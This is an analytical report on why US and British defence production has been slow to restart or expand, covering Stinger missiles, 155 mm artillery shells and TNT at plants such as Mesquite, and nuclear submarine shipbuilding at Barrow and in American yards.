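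It is unclear whether output reached 60 a month on time. Raytheon did not say what rate it was doubling, and neither it nor the Army appears to have published a count of Stingers delivered in 2025 or 2026. In April 2025, Defense One (2025) still gave 2026 as the earliest date for high-rate production. HigherGov, a website that compiles US contract records, lists the May 2022 order as running until about September 2027, past its original completion date of June 2026. Deliveries may have slipped, or the Army may have added work to the order, whose maximum value has grown to $750 million.

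### The line had not closed

The Stinger had "been out of production for 20 years", as Kremer said in the same interview and other accounts repeat, but only for the US armed forces. In April 2022 the missile was in "limited production" for a foreign customer, according to Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine*. Raytheon had won a $321 million contract for Stinger production in July 2021, seven months before the invasion, as MilitaryLeak reported in *Raytheon Awarded $320 Million US Army Contract for Stinger Surface-to-Air Missile Production* (2021). Loidolt calls the line "cold", but notes that Raytheon had started and stopped the programme seven times to fill foreign orders.

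These foreign orders kept part of the supply chain active. Each Stinger has a small launch motor, which throws it clear of the operator, and a larger flight motor. Aerojet Rocketdyne, the motor maker, moved this work to its Camden plant in 2007. According to its parent company, L3Harris (2024), the plant had made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors by March 2024, for foreign customers and for the Army's life-extension programme, which replaces ageing parts in stored missiles. If every new missile needed a new launch motor, Raytheon built at most about ten missiles a month on average over those 17 years, so output of 40 a month must have been unusually high.

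The foreign orders gave Raytheon's assemblers occasional work but did much less for the makers of electronic parts. The customer supplied many of the obsolete components from a limited remaining pool, so Raytheon could assemble missiles without anyone making those components. Part of the supply chain disappeared during this period.

The Army had little reason to intervene. Its stocks were full, and it was already planning to replace the Stinger. The life-extension programme also kept old missiles usable, so the Army could go for years without finding out whether anyone could still make all the parts of a new one.

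### The missing electronics

The hardest part to replace was the dual detector assembly, a sensor with one detector for infrared light and another for ultraviolet. It sits in the seeker, the section at the front of the missile that finds and follows the target. A manufacturer had stopped making one of the assembly's parts. The Army wanted a new assembly that matched the old one physically and functionally, and the design had to pass a series of qualification tests before Raytheon could put it into missiles. Raytheon could use old detectors until they ran out. The Army expected the first missiles with the new design in 2026.

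More than three and a half years would therefore pass between the May 2022 order and the first missile with a new detector. The Department of Defense's average for a complex redesign is about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the Stinger figure includes time to build the missiles, but it suggests that the work was slow even for a redesign.

Hayes said in June 2023 that Raytheon was also redesigning circuit cards and other components. The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 still included redesigns of some custom chips, the detector assembly, and a sensor that measures the missile's roll, according to HigherGov's *Stinger Mods*. The Army cited both obsolescence and limited production capacity as reasons for these redesigns. Even if suppliers can still make a part, they may not be able to make enough of it to raise missile production.

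Obsolete parts were common in the weapons the United States was replacing. GAO's *Ukraine* describes an unnamed missile programme that had to redesign a microcircuit assembly and planned to take parts from retired weapons in the meantime. Another programme faced waits of up to 34 months for circuit cards and other electronics. It held the wait to 19 months by buying some parts early, which works only while someone still makes them.

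### Hand assembly and retired teachers

Workers assemble the Stinger largely by hand, including the nose cone. Much of Raytheon's workforce had trained on newer missiles, such as the Tomahawk and the AMRAAM, and most of the people with Stinger skills had retired. Raytheon brought back former employees in their seventies to teach new staff, using drawings from the late 1970s.

Raytheon probably needed retirees to teach because the crew already making Stingers was too small to expand production and train newcomers at the same time. The company has not said how many retirees returned, what they taught, or how quickly their pupils reached an acceptable standard. Their return shows that Raytheon thought its drawings and current staff were not enough, but it does not show how much time the retirees saved. After another ten or fifteen years, almost none of the original workers would probably have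 been available, which is what Birkler told planners to assume.

Automation could not easily replace the missing workers. Kremer said that Raytheon would have to redesign the entire seeker to automate its assembly, and the changed weapon would then need a lengthy certification. The company was already redesigning the detector, but the Army wanted the new detector to match the old one, which avoided changing the rest of the seeker. Raytheon therefore kept the 1980s assembly methods and still needed people who knew them.

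Raytheon took test equipment out of warehouses where, Kremer said, it had gathered spider webs. It was not enough for the higher production rate, and GAO found that the Department of Defense had put $101 million into new Stinger test equipment. Each missile has to pass its tests before the Army will accept it, so a missile maker needs enough test stations as well as assemblers.

Rocket motors were another constraint, according to Loidolt, even though Aerojet Rocketdyne had continued to make them. The company knew how to make a Stinger motor, but it was also struggling to deliver motors for other missiles whose production was rising.

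### Which cause took longest?

Raytheon could train workers, prepare the factory and redesign parts at the same time, so the delivery date would depend on whichever took longest. Kremer attributed the 30 months largely to setting up the factory and training staff, while Hayes emphasised the redesign. If the 30 months began with the order, the factory and workers would have been ready more than a year before the first missiles with new detectors were due, but if the period began with the interview, everything would have been ready at about the same time.

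Even a full crew of experienced assemblers could not have filled the order much sooner unless Raytheon had enough old detectors. An ample stock of detectors would have helped more than an experienced crew, but Raytheon would still have needed time to train people and prepare the equipment. The number of old detectors left is not public, so how much each cause contributed to the delay is unclear.

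The long gap in US orders caused the shortages of both parts and people. Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, told the Senate in April 2022 that the problem was "the government not paying to maintain production capacity". Without that funding, she said, test equipment stops working and links in the supply chain break (The Washington Times (2022)).

Future demand was still uncertain after new orders arrived. GAO lists the Stinger among five weapons for which the Pentagon was not pursuing a multiyear contract. Officials' reasons included uncertain demand and the short remaining life of older programmes. The Army's budget line for buying and upgrading Stingers rose from nothing in 2021 to $304 million in 2022, then fell to $275,000 in 2023. The Army was also still developing a successor and planned to spend $215 million on it in fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveGov. A component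 maker might reasonably hesitate to invest in parts for a missile with irregular orders and a replacement in development.

Demand later became steadier. The Army awarded another large Stinger contract in September 2025, with work to run until September 2031 (GovCon Wire). Germany's parliament approved a purchase, and Taiwan signalled plans for roughly 2,000 missiles, according to Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air defense*. Raytheon had already called demand "historically high" when it announced the Diehl agreement that August (Fiorenza).

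### Why other missiles rose faster

Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other missiles that the United States gave to Ukraine. The Javelin is a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, GMLRS is a guided rocket that troops launch from a vehicle, and the PAC-3 MSE is an interceptor for the Patriot air defence system. The output figures in the table are Department of Defense figures reported by Nicastro and colleagues, except the Stinger's, which is based on the Army's plan.

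| Missile | Monthly output, 2022 | Monthly output, 2024 | Change | Before the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 21 | 42 | +100% | Army bought more than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021; factory expansion began in 2019 |
| GMLRS | 833 | 1,167 | +40% | Army and foreign partners bought more than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 |
| Javelin | 175 | 200 | +14% | Combined US and foreign orders kept the line at a minimum rate |
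| Stinger | About 40 | Not published | 60 a month planned by 2025 | Occasional foreign orders only |

Loidolt attributes the differences to decisions made before the war. The GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime supply of custom chips for its guidance sets, and by 2021 the manufacturer was adding a second source of rocket motors. Managers of the PAC-3 MSE had a schedule for redesigning the missile as parts became obsolete. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already planned to raise production to 500 missiles a year, and the expanded factory opened in late 2022.

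Emergency funding does not explain the slow increase in Stinger production well. By January 2024 the Pentagon had committed $121 million to expanding GMLRS production, $101 million to the Stinger and $78 million to the Javelin, though most of its expansion spending went to artillery shells. The Stinger received nearly as much as GMLRS, but Raytheon had to replace missing parts before it could make full use of new equipment.

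Four missiles are too few to prove Loidolt's case, and he acknowledges that they are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. The two whose output rose fastest are the newest designs. GMLRS dates from 2005 and the PAC-3 MSE from 2015, against 1996 for the Javelin and 1981 for the Stinger, so newer electronics may explain some of the difference. Even GMLRS needed an updated guidance set by the end of 2023 because of obsolete parts. The comparison also ends in 2024, which favours factories that were already expanding. The last of the Javelin's new test stations were not due to be working until late 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence*, and its makers aimed to raise output from 2,400 missiles a year to 3,960 by the end of 2026.

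The Javelin is still the most useful comparison for judging how much lost know-how mattered. Its makers had a working line and current staff, yet output rose by only 14 per cent in two years. They were short of rocket motors, workers, tools and test equipment. Loidolt recommends paying to keep selected lines active and counting production as part of military readiness. The Javelin case suggests that orders supporting only a minimum rate would preserve the know-how, but that a rapid increase would also require spare capacity at the factory and its suppliers.

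The European expansion will involve another restart. Diehl will make Stinger parts, which its predecessor companies last made in 2002.

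## Why has new money not restored artillery shell production?

The 155 mm artillery shell is much simpler than the Stinger, and American factories never stopped making it. It is a steel cylinder about 33 inches long and packed with explosive. A howitzer can fire it about ten miles. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 of these shells a month. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, and the government invested $4.5 billion toward that goal, according to the Polish trade publication Altair. In March 2026, output was 36,000 a month.

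The output figures come from the *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Department of War Office of Inspector General. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The watchdog found that donations to Ukraine, training and foreign sales had taken more than 3.6 million shells from US stocks since the war began, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing them would take about 21 years at the pre-war rate, eight years at the March 2026 rate and three years at 100,000 a month, even if the Army fired and sold none in the meantime.

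### Bodies, explosive and filling

A metal-parts plant forms steel into an empty shell body, and a chemical plant makes the explosive, usually TNT. Another plant fills the body, adds the remaining components and packs the finished shell for shipment. The Army calls this last stage "load, assemble and pack".

Each shell needs a body, a charge of explosive and a place on a filling line, so the slowest stage limits output. Spare bodies can cover a shortage for some months, but after that the extra capacity at other stages goes unused. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but without a troubled new plant in Mesquite, Texas, its planned supply of bodies is only 71,000 a month. Army Times reported that the Inspector General therefore called body production "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month.

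The table shows monthly figures for each plant that makes shell bodies, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*. General Dynamics, an American defence company, runs all except the Canadian plant.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
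| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 | About 5,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 | About 55,000 |

In March 2026, monthly output of shell bodies exceeded the Army's output of finished shells by about 10,000, so bodies may not have been the only limit. Some bodies may have been waiting to be filled or have gone to other customers. The Army had also missed its targets for filling capacity, so filling may have been the slower stage then.

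### Early gains and a plateau

Output doubled quickly. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reports that the Army's plants were supplying more than 28,000 shells a month in 2023. The Army then expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of 2024. In 2025 it was making 40,000 a month and delayed its goal of 100,000 to mid-2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. The Inspector General's figure for the following March was slightly lower than 40,000. The two figures may count different things, but they show no growth over that period.

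The Army does not appear to have published a later figure. A former Army official told ProPublica in June 2026 that the United States was still not close to making 100,000 shells a month.

The early increase came from plants that were already working. The Army-owned Scranton plant occupies brick buildings more than a century old and uses a forging method that dates from around the Korean War. Its workers could make more shells by that method, but the plant needs better machinery to more than double its output again. The Inspector General attributed Scranton's shortfall to problems upgrading its equipment. Officials at the plant also complained about General Dynamics' maintenance, responsiveness and timeliness. Wilkes-Barre met its target under the same company, so it is hard to argue that General Dynamics had forgotten how to make shell bodies.

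### The shortcut at Mesquite

By 2022, General Dynamics was the only American producer of 155 mm shell bodies. To expand production, Firat Gezen, who ran the company's ammunition business, proposed buying a production line from Repkon, a Turkish firm that had never held a Pentagon contract. The more obvious option was to copy the Scranton plant, where giant presses shape very hot steel. Repkon's process added a step called flow-forming, which squeezes and stretches the steel in a fast-spinning machine. In principle, the same equipment could make shells of several calibres. Repkon also had a line available, and Army officials expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new conventional equipment.

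Repkon had designed the line to make the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is longer and heavier and uses a different steel. Four former Army and General Dynamics officials told ProPublica that the equipment had never made an M795. Nobody had shown that the process worked for the shell the Army needed, which was a more serious problem than the condition of the machinery. Some accounts, including one in Stars and Stripes (2026), call it "older equipment", which can suggest that the Army bought worn-out machines.

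Repkon said other countries were using its machines to make the M107, but it would not let the Army or General Dynamics inspect those lines, citing its customers' privacy. The Army still ordered three lines, two more than Gezen had proposed. The Army told ProPublica that it could not formally test a line until all the machinery was in place. That explains why it did not test the first line before buying it, but not why it ordered two more before the first had made an acceptable shell.

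The Army issued the first contract in November 2022, and General Dynamics was missing milestones within seven months. In April 2024, a month before the plant opened, the company missed a scheduled first-article test, which would have shown whether its shells met the specification. It missed another in June 2025, and that August the Army stopped work on two of the plant's lines. The Inspector General put the Army's spending on the plant at $469 million, and the Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million.

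Former workers said the presses had to be hit regularly with a sledgehammer and still misshaped nearly every shell. The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel, and robots caught fire while moving hot metal. Repkon's staff refused to answer most questions about the flow-forming machines and, according to five former employees, withheld passwords for important equipment. General Dynamics had therefore bought machinery without the know-how to run it. Repkon's staff may have lacked that know-how too, because they seemed as puzzled by the faults as the Americans were.

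General Dynamics called ProPublica's account false and misleading but did not specify any errors. It told the Inspector General that it had met or exceeded requirements. Many of ProPublica's sources were anonymous former employees, so some details may be wrong. But the Inspector General separately found that the plant had made no shell bodies that met the contract's specifications.

Army officials had recommended General Dynamics partly because it had 20 years' experience of making shell bodies at Scranton, but that experience was with a different process. Benkard found that only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience with an airliner carried over even to a shorter version of the same plane. Less would probably carry over to a new forming method with a new supplier's machines.

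Emergency contracting made it easier to proceed without answering these questions. The Army considered no competing proposals and let work begin before the parties had settled the terms. Congress did not relax the usual rules for Ukraine-related contracts until December 2022, a month after the first Mesquite award, so the new law cannot explain the original choice. A former Army official blamed "incredible pressure to go fast".

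### What the Army plans now

The Army let work resume in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reported that General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money and end its partnership with Repkon. General Dynamics is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton and expects to begin production in 2027.

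The revised plan for Mesquite is two lines making 20,000 bodies a month, mainly for foreign buyers. The Army wants another 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028. If Scranton and Ingersoll also reach their targets, the total would be

$$71{,}000 + 20{,}000 + 9{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

This leaves no margin, and the Army would reach its goal about three years late. The Inspector General was sceptical because the Army had not explained how a plant with no acceptable output would reach the new rate. The search for other suppliers was also at an early stage. SamSearch (2026), a website that compiles government contract notices, lists a March 2026 survey in which the Army asked which firms could make the bodies, with deliveries from fiscal year 2029.

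The filling plants are further along. A new plant in Camden, Arkansas, has two lines that should together finish 50,000 shells a month, according to Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*. The Army has opened another in Parsons, Kansas, according to its announcement *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*.

In Iowa, the existing line dates from the Second World War and is near the end of its working life. In August 2025, the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a replacement (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). Construction began in July 2026 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). If the target of 140,000 shells a month depends on the new plant, its builders have only 17 months to finish it and get it working.

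### Making TNT again

TNT production is closer to the usual idea of a lost industry. The United States has not made TNT since 1986 and relies entirely on foreign suppliers, according to Newsday. In November 2024 the Army gave Repkon USA, an American company co-founded by the chief executive of the Turkish firm Repkon, a $435 million contract to build a TNT plant in Graham, Kentucky.

WKMS (2024), a Kentucky radio station, reported that the company expected to start construction within six months and make its first TNT in about three years. Production would then begin in late 2027, 41 years after it ended in America. Someone who was 30 when the last American plant closed would be 71. The contract runs for five years, according to GovConWire (2025). In August 2026, ProPublica described the company as still setting up the factory. By then the company had renamed itself Paligen Technologies,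 and it said that it was wholly separate from Repkon in Turkey.

The original workforce has probably gone, but foreign factories still make TNT, so a buyer can look for expertise abroad. The Kentucky company plans to use the same basic chemistry as the old plants but a different production method, because the wartime factories caused pollution and the new one must not discharge wastewater. FOGBANK and plutonium-238 both show that changing the method can cause trouble even when the makers know the science. How quickly the Kentucky plant produces acceptable TNT will therefore be better evidence about restarting a lost industry than anything that has happened so far with shell bodies.

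Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), an independent tracker, finds that Europe's capacity to forge shells is already growing faster than its supply of explosives and propellant. European deliveries also remain far below the annual capacity that manufacturers have announced. Announced capacity is a poor basis for comparing Europe with the United States, because the Mesquite plant would have counted as 30,000 shells a month regardless of how many it made.

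### The Army's 1992 list

Many of these difficulties also appear in the list of restart problems that the Army's munitions command drew up for Birkler in 1992. The list covers production lines that had stopped, so comparing it with the shell programme helps separate the problems of restarting production from those of expanding it.

| Problem on the 1992 list | Shell production since 2022 |
|---|---|
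| Nobody available has run the line | Scranton had an experienced workforce, but Repkon's process was new to General Dynamics |
| Modern machines need new programming and training | Robots and forming machines at Mesquite failed repeatedly |
| Machines break down after standing idle | Scranton and Iowa had old machines, but they were in use |
| Safety and environmental rules have changed | The Kentucky TNT plant needs a cleaner production method |
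| Suppliers have gone out of business | The Army has to buy its TNT abroad |
| The whole process must qualify again | Mesquite missed two first-article tests |

According to the same list, learning takes longer when a line has more new people, and a plant gets better at finding and correcting faults the longer it runs. Wilkes-Barre and Scranton had that experience, but Mesquite had a new workforce and no earlier run of good shells to compare with the bad ones. Its engineers therefore had little to help them tell whether a machine was faulty or the process itself could not work.

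Some of the other problems on the list do not fit the shell programme well. The command reported that specifications could be out of date and that packaging lines might need updating, but neither problem appears in the published explanations for the shortfall. The list fits best at Mesquite and in Kentucky, where companies are starting new plants, and is least useful for explaining the trouble at Scranton.

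### How much of the shortfall is lost know-how?

The plant figures do not support the view that the United States missed its target because it has forgotten how to make artillery shells. Mesquite accounts for about 55 per cent of the missing shell bodies, mainly because of a risky new process. Scranton accounts for another 36 per cent, which the Inspector General blamed on equipment upgrades. The remaining 9 per cent comes from Ingersoll, where the cause is unclear. Meanwhile, Wilkes-Barre was making 21,000 acceptable bodies a month, more than the country's entire pre-war output of shells.

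Slow expansion is also normal in an industry that still has its know-how. Loidolt describes a Defense Department exercise from 1982, when the United States still made its own TNT. It found that a six-month effort to raise weapons production would bring only a "negligible increase". The reasons included slow delivery of components, shortages of specialised equipment, and dependence on single suppliers.

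Choosing the machinery for a new shell plant and getting it to work takes different know-how from running an old one, and that know-how may have been missing. Gezen's division had mostly carried out smaller expansions of existing factories, using traditional methods. Former officials told ProPublica that the staff who inspected Repkon's machinery in Turkey included too few experts who could spot defects. Y-12 had a similar weakness when it built its FOGBANK plant after 30 years without building a new manufacturing facility.

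It is hard to tell how much this lack of practice mattered at Mesquite. Army officials knew that the Turkish line was for an older shell and called the project "high-risk, high reward", but they accepted the risk because they were in a hurry. More experienced engineers might have argued harder against the purchase, but they would have faced the same pressure to move quickly, so bad judgement is at least as good an explanation as lost skill.

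The original shortcut probably added more time than it saved. General Dynamics expects to get traditional machines working at Mesquite within about 18 months of its agreement with the Army. If it had ordered similar machines in November 2022, the plant could have started production in late 2025, even if getting them working had taken three years. That would still have missed the Army's deadline, and the company's current schedule may be too optimistic.

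Demand could become a problem again before the new capacity is ready. The former official who spoke to ProPublica said conventional ammunition was "back on the back burner" because the war with Iran had shifted attention to missiles and interceptors. In November 2026, GAO warned that the Defense Department had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). A firm deciding whether to make shell bodies for delivery in 2029 has reason to wonder how many the Army will want by then.

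Mesquite's second attempt should help show what went wrong with the first. If the traditional machines soon make acceptable shell bodies, Repkon's process was probably the main problem. If they also fail, General Dynamics's ability to set up a new plant will look much more doubtful, since Scranton has used similar methods for decades. The result will be harder to interpret because the company has furloughed or laid off most of the Mesquite workers, so the new lines may start with people who weren't part of the first attempt. Cushman's *GD–OTS teams with Deterrence to bring AI to manufacturing facilities* reports that the company is also bringing in AI to coordinate its factories. The supplier, Deterrence, is three years old and has never held a Defense Department contract.

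## Why is naval shipbuilding hard to rebuild?

Naval shipbuilding in the United States and Britain has lost much of the wider industry that supported it, whereas an aircraft maker reopening a line can usually draw on an industry that still employs people in related trades. Shipyards left the business, experienced people retired, and many makers of specialised parts found other customers. Both countries still build nuclear submarines, but the first of Britain's current attack submarines was almost five years late, and the US Navy has been receiving little more than half as many attack submarines as it orders.

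### Few yards and few ships

Raytheon planned to build 60 Stingers a month, while American yards complete one or two attack submarines a year. Birkler found that ships seldom have a continuous production run. The Navy orders them one at a time and often splits a design between two yards. It can reorder an old design at almost any time, as long as the drawings, the equipment and a suitable yard survive. A pause between two ships therefore matters less than the loss of a yard, because a yard is a huge installation with a trained staff and is hard to duplicate.

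The table shows how many Navy ships over 1,000 tons came from the six most productive American yards. The last row includes ships that were still due when Birkler published in 1993.

| Period | Six yards | All other yards | Six yards' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 101 | 104 | 49% |
| 1970s | 124 | 48 | 72% |
| 1980s | 112 | 45 | 71% |
| 1990–94 | 69 | 8 | 90% |

Six yards kept up their output while the others almost stopped building for the Navy, falling from 104 ships in a decade to 8 in five years. Birkler chose the six by their output over the whole period, which exaggerates the trend a little, but the fall is too large for that to explain. By 1993 only two of the six, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, could build nuclear-powered ships, and they were the only yards still building submarines.

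Five of the six yards, all but Avondale in Louisiana, are still in the business. They are among the eight yards that build most Navy and Coast Guard ships, according to *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

Building few ships also slows learning. Wartime American yards built thousands of Liberty ships, but Britain plans only seven submarines in its current class. If the labour needed for each submarine followed the 85 per cent learning curve typical of aircraft, the seventh would still take 63 per cent as much labour as the first. Birkler put the usual time from order to launch at four to five years, with another year before a ship is fully operational. A shipyard worker may therefore see a particular stage of construction only a few times in a decade.

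Much of the skilled work is outfitting, the installation of pipes, cables and machinery inside the hull. A submarine is so tightly packed that a pipe fitted too early can block the route for something else. Welders already need long training, and for nuclear work they must also meet strict quality standards. Birkler expected that if production of critical reactor parts stopped completely and the staff dispersed, it would take several years to assemble, train and qualify a new team. Building the ship would take about five more, so the first delivery could be ten or more years away.

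Birkler roughly calculated that, for most weapons, it was better to close a production line if the break would last longer than one or two years. Reactor parts were an exception, because low-rate production might be worth its high cost.

### Britain's long wait for a new submarine

The shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines and employed more than 13,000 people at its height. In 2011 RAND published a history of the yard's latest programme, the Astute class, in its series *Learning from Experience*. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the study, and the researchers interviewed former programme managers and staff at the yard.

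Britain's Ministry of Defence began planning a new attack submarine in the 1980s. When the Cold War ended, it gave up its ambitious first concept and asked for a cheaper update of the Trafalgar class. RAND estimated that this change effectively delayed the new design by a decade. By the time the ministry signed a contract in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since Britain last designed a nuclear submarine, the missile-carrying Vanguard class. Employment at the Barrow shipyard fell to about 3,000.

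The gap between the Vanguard and Astute submarine classes affected different trades at different times, and designers waited longest. The Barrow shipyard started the last Vanguard in February 1993 and the first Astute in January 2001, so the workers who begin a hull waited nearly eight years. Those who test finished submarines had work until the last Vanguard entered service in November 1999, then had no new one to test until Astute's launch in 2007.

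Barrow filled some of the time by building an oil tanker for the Navy and two amphibious ships. This kept people employed, but RAND judged that designing and building fairly simple surface ships was very different from designing and building nuclear submarines. The work also took time away from the Astute programme, because Barrow's remaining designers had to work on both.

The ministry assumed the new submarine could use many parts from the Vanguard and Trafalgar classes, but most of that equipment was no longer available. Many approved suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped, and finding suitable replacements delayed the design further.

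### An inexperienced buyer and builder

The ministry lost much of its own expertise in the same years. It had employed hundreds of engineers and designers to draw up the initial design of each class, and kept about 50 people at Barrow to check the work. As part of a wider effort to shrink government, it handed responsibility for the design to industry and cut its staff at the yard to four. It expected its experts to move to the private sector, but many had already retired or changed careers.

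Two teams bid for the contract. One included the owner of the Barrow yard and Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors. The other, led by the electronics company GEC Marconi, had little or no experience of submarines. Barrow's bid allowed for higher prices from suppliers who had not made submarine equipment for years. Someone RAND interviewed called the bid "an expensive and dull design". The ministry preferred GEC Marconi's cheaper and more innovative bid, and negotiated the price down to £2.4 billion. The allowance for unexpected problems fell from £451 million to £133 million.

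GEC Marconi bought the Barrow yard during the competition, but had to keep the yard's bidding team separate from its own to keep the contest fair. The yard's staff saw the details only after GEC Marconi had won, and then realised that the winning team did not understand how hard the contract would be to fulfil. Some of the know-how the programme needed was therefore still in Britain when the contract was signed, but the people who had it could not warn the winning bidder.

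The ministry had expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten did. It also expected three-dimensional design software to cut the cost, but the software needed extensive changes for submarine work, and few British designers knew how to use it. The design team worked at Farnborough in southern England, far from the experienced designers at Barrow, and had almost no contact with the workers who would build the submarine or the crews who would operate it.

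Construction began before most of the drawings were complete. The contract tied payments to measures such as the amount of pipe installed, so the yard fitted pipes and cables before the design was ready and later had to rip many of them out. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, which was still designing and building submarines for the US Navy. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute. Around a dozen moved to Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and drew up a master schedule. They also taught Barrow a newer way to outfit a submarine, in which workers stand a section of hull on end and install much of the equipment before joining that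 section to the next. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director at Barrow.

The new drawings caused trouble at first because they were too detailed. Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and relied on long experience to decide how to build what they showed. The new drawings specified the steps, and the workforce had to learn to follow them while the designers adapted them to the yard. People from another company therefore wrote down, for the yard's next workers, some of what its older workers had known in practice. Some old habits were not worth keeping, such as limiting pipes to two metres, the length a worker could carry down into the hull, which required many extra welds.

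Astute's difficulties continued after its launch in June 2007. That September an oil pump failed and damaged two of its turbine generators. The Barrow shipyard had not tested a new submarine for about ten years, or the first of a class for almost 17, and no one had planned how to test each requirement at the time it was set. Experienced staff at the Devonport dockyard, which refuels and repairs Britain's submarines, might have helped with the tests, but they worked for a different company and did not take part.

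The Royal Navy commissioned Astute in August 2010. RAND cites a 2009 report by the UK's National Audit Office that put the contract at £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price and the first submarine at 57 months late.

RAND traced most of the programme's lessons to the end of the Cold War and cuts in government spending, which created the gap and left the ministry unable to supervise the work. The study does not estimate how much of the delay came from lost skill and how much from poor decisions. An uninterrupted design team would probably have caught the mistaken assumption about reusing old systems, but experience alone would not have protected the programme from a contract that rewarded the yard for installing pipe too soon.

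### Did the later submarines recover?

In December 2003 the ministry took back some of the risk under a new contract. It added about £430 million, and the builder, by then part of BAE Systems, absorbed about £250 million. The price rose by another £580 million in 2007, largely because of inflation and because the yard did not get other work it had expected. By 2011 more than 30 ministry staff were working at Barrow, the main suppliers were meeting every quarter, and the yard had put workshops and tools beside each submarine so that workers spent less time fetching tools.

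These changes had not yet shortened construction. Astute took about six and a half years from the start of its hull to its launch. The second of the class, Ambush, took more than seven, from October 2003 to 2011. The comparison is rough, because the yard was still fixing problems with Astute during those years and may have held Ambush back deliberately. But many of RAND's interviewees said that Barrow was not applying the lessons of the first submarine to the next ones. Not all the changes that the ministry had required on Astute after testing had been made to the later submarines.

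RAND recommended comparing the cost of continuous work with the cost of stopping and starting again, and allowing time and money to rebuild skills if a gap is cheaper. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012), drawing on the same series of studies, warned that skills in submarine design, construction, testing and management fade unless people deliberately record and use what they have learned.

### American output in 2026

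The United States never stopped building nuclear submarines, yet its yards have slowed. Labs reports that the yards took five to six years to build a submarine or destroyer in the 2000s and now take nine to ten. The Navy bought two Virginia-class attack submarines a year for most of the past decade, but production averaged 1.1 a year over the two years to April 2026. At those rates, the backlog would grow by nine submarines a decade.

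Oakley (2026) reports in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testimony for GAO, that in June 2025 the yards were building Virginia-class submarines at a pace of one a year. The Navy accepted two that year, both more than three years late. The first of the larger Columbia-class missile submarines, the Navy's top priority, was at least 18 months behind its contract date.

Recent deliveries are more encouraging. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy commissioned two Virginia-class submarines in early 2026 and expects delivery of two more by about January 2027. If they arrive on time, the Navy will have received four submarines in 14 months. Deliveries tend to bunch when submarines are years behind schedule, so this does not yet prove that the yards can sustain two a year.

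Hours worked on submarine construction rose from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. New workers need more hours for the same job, so this 30 per cent increase in hours will probably raise submarine output by less than 30 per cent. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that the first Columbia-class submarine is back on course for delivery in 2028 after the rate of work on it more than doubled.

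The US Navy wants two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia-class submarine a year. Under its current plan, it aims to meet its delivery goals in 2031–2032 (Willett, 2026, *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*).

### What $10 billion bought

The Department of Defense has spent more than $10 billion since fiscal year 2018 to strengthen the submarine industry, on top of the price of the submarines. The money has gone to suppliers, shipyard buildings, new manufacturing technology, and recruitment and training. Navy officials told GAO they will need "significantly more" in total but could not say how much.

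It is hard to tell what this spending achieved. GAO examined the files for the 15 most expensive projects and found that the department had recorded the starting point, expected result and later progress for only a few. Only three files contained monthly updates, and the file on a $254 million improvement to one shipbuilder's facilities had no record of monitoring.

Labs found that delays to Virginia-class submarines and destroyers grew slightly between 2025 and 2026 despite the investment. The money was not necessarily wasted, because a submarine delivered in 2025 may have spent most of its construction in yards that had not yet benefited, and new workers and suppliers take years to become productive. But the Navy has planned as though improvement were certain. In 2025 GAO criticised it for setting goals that assumed the industry would perform better than it ever had.

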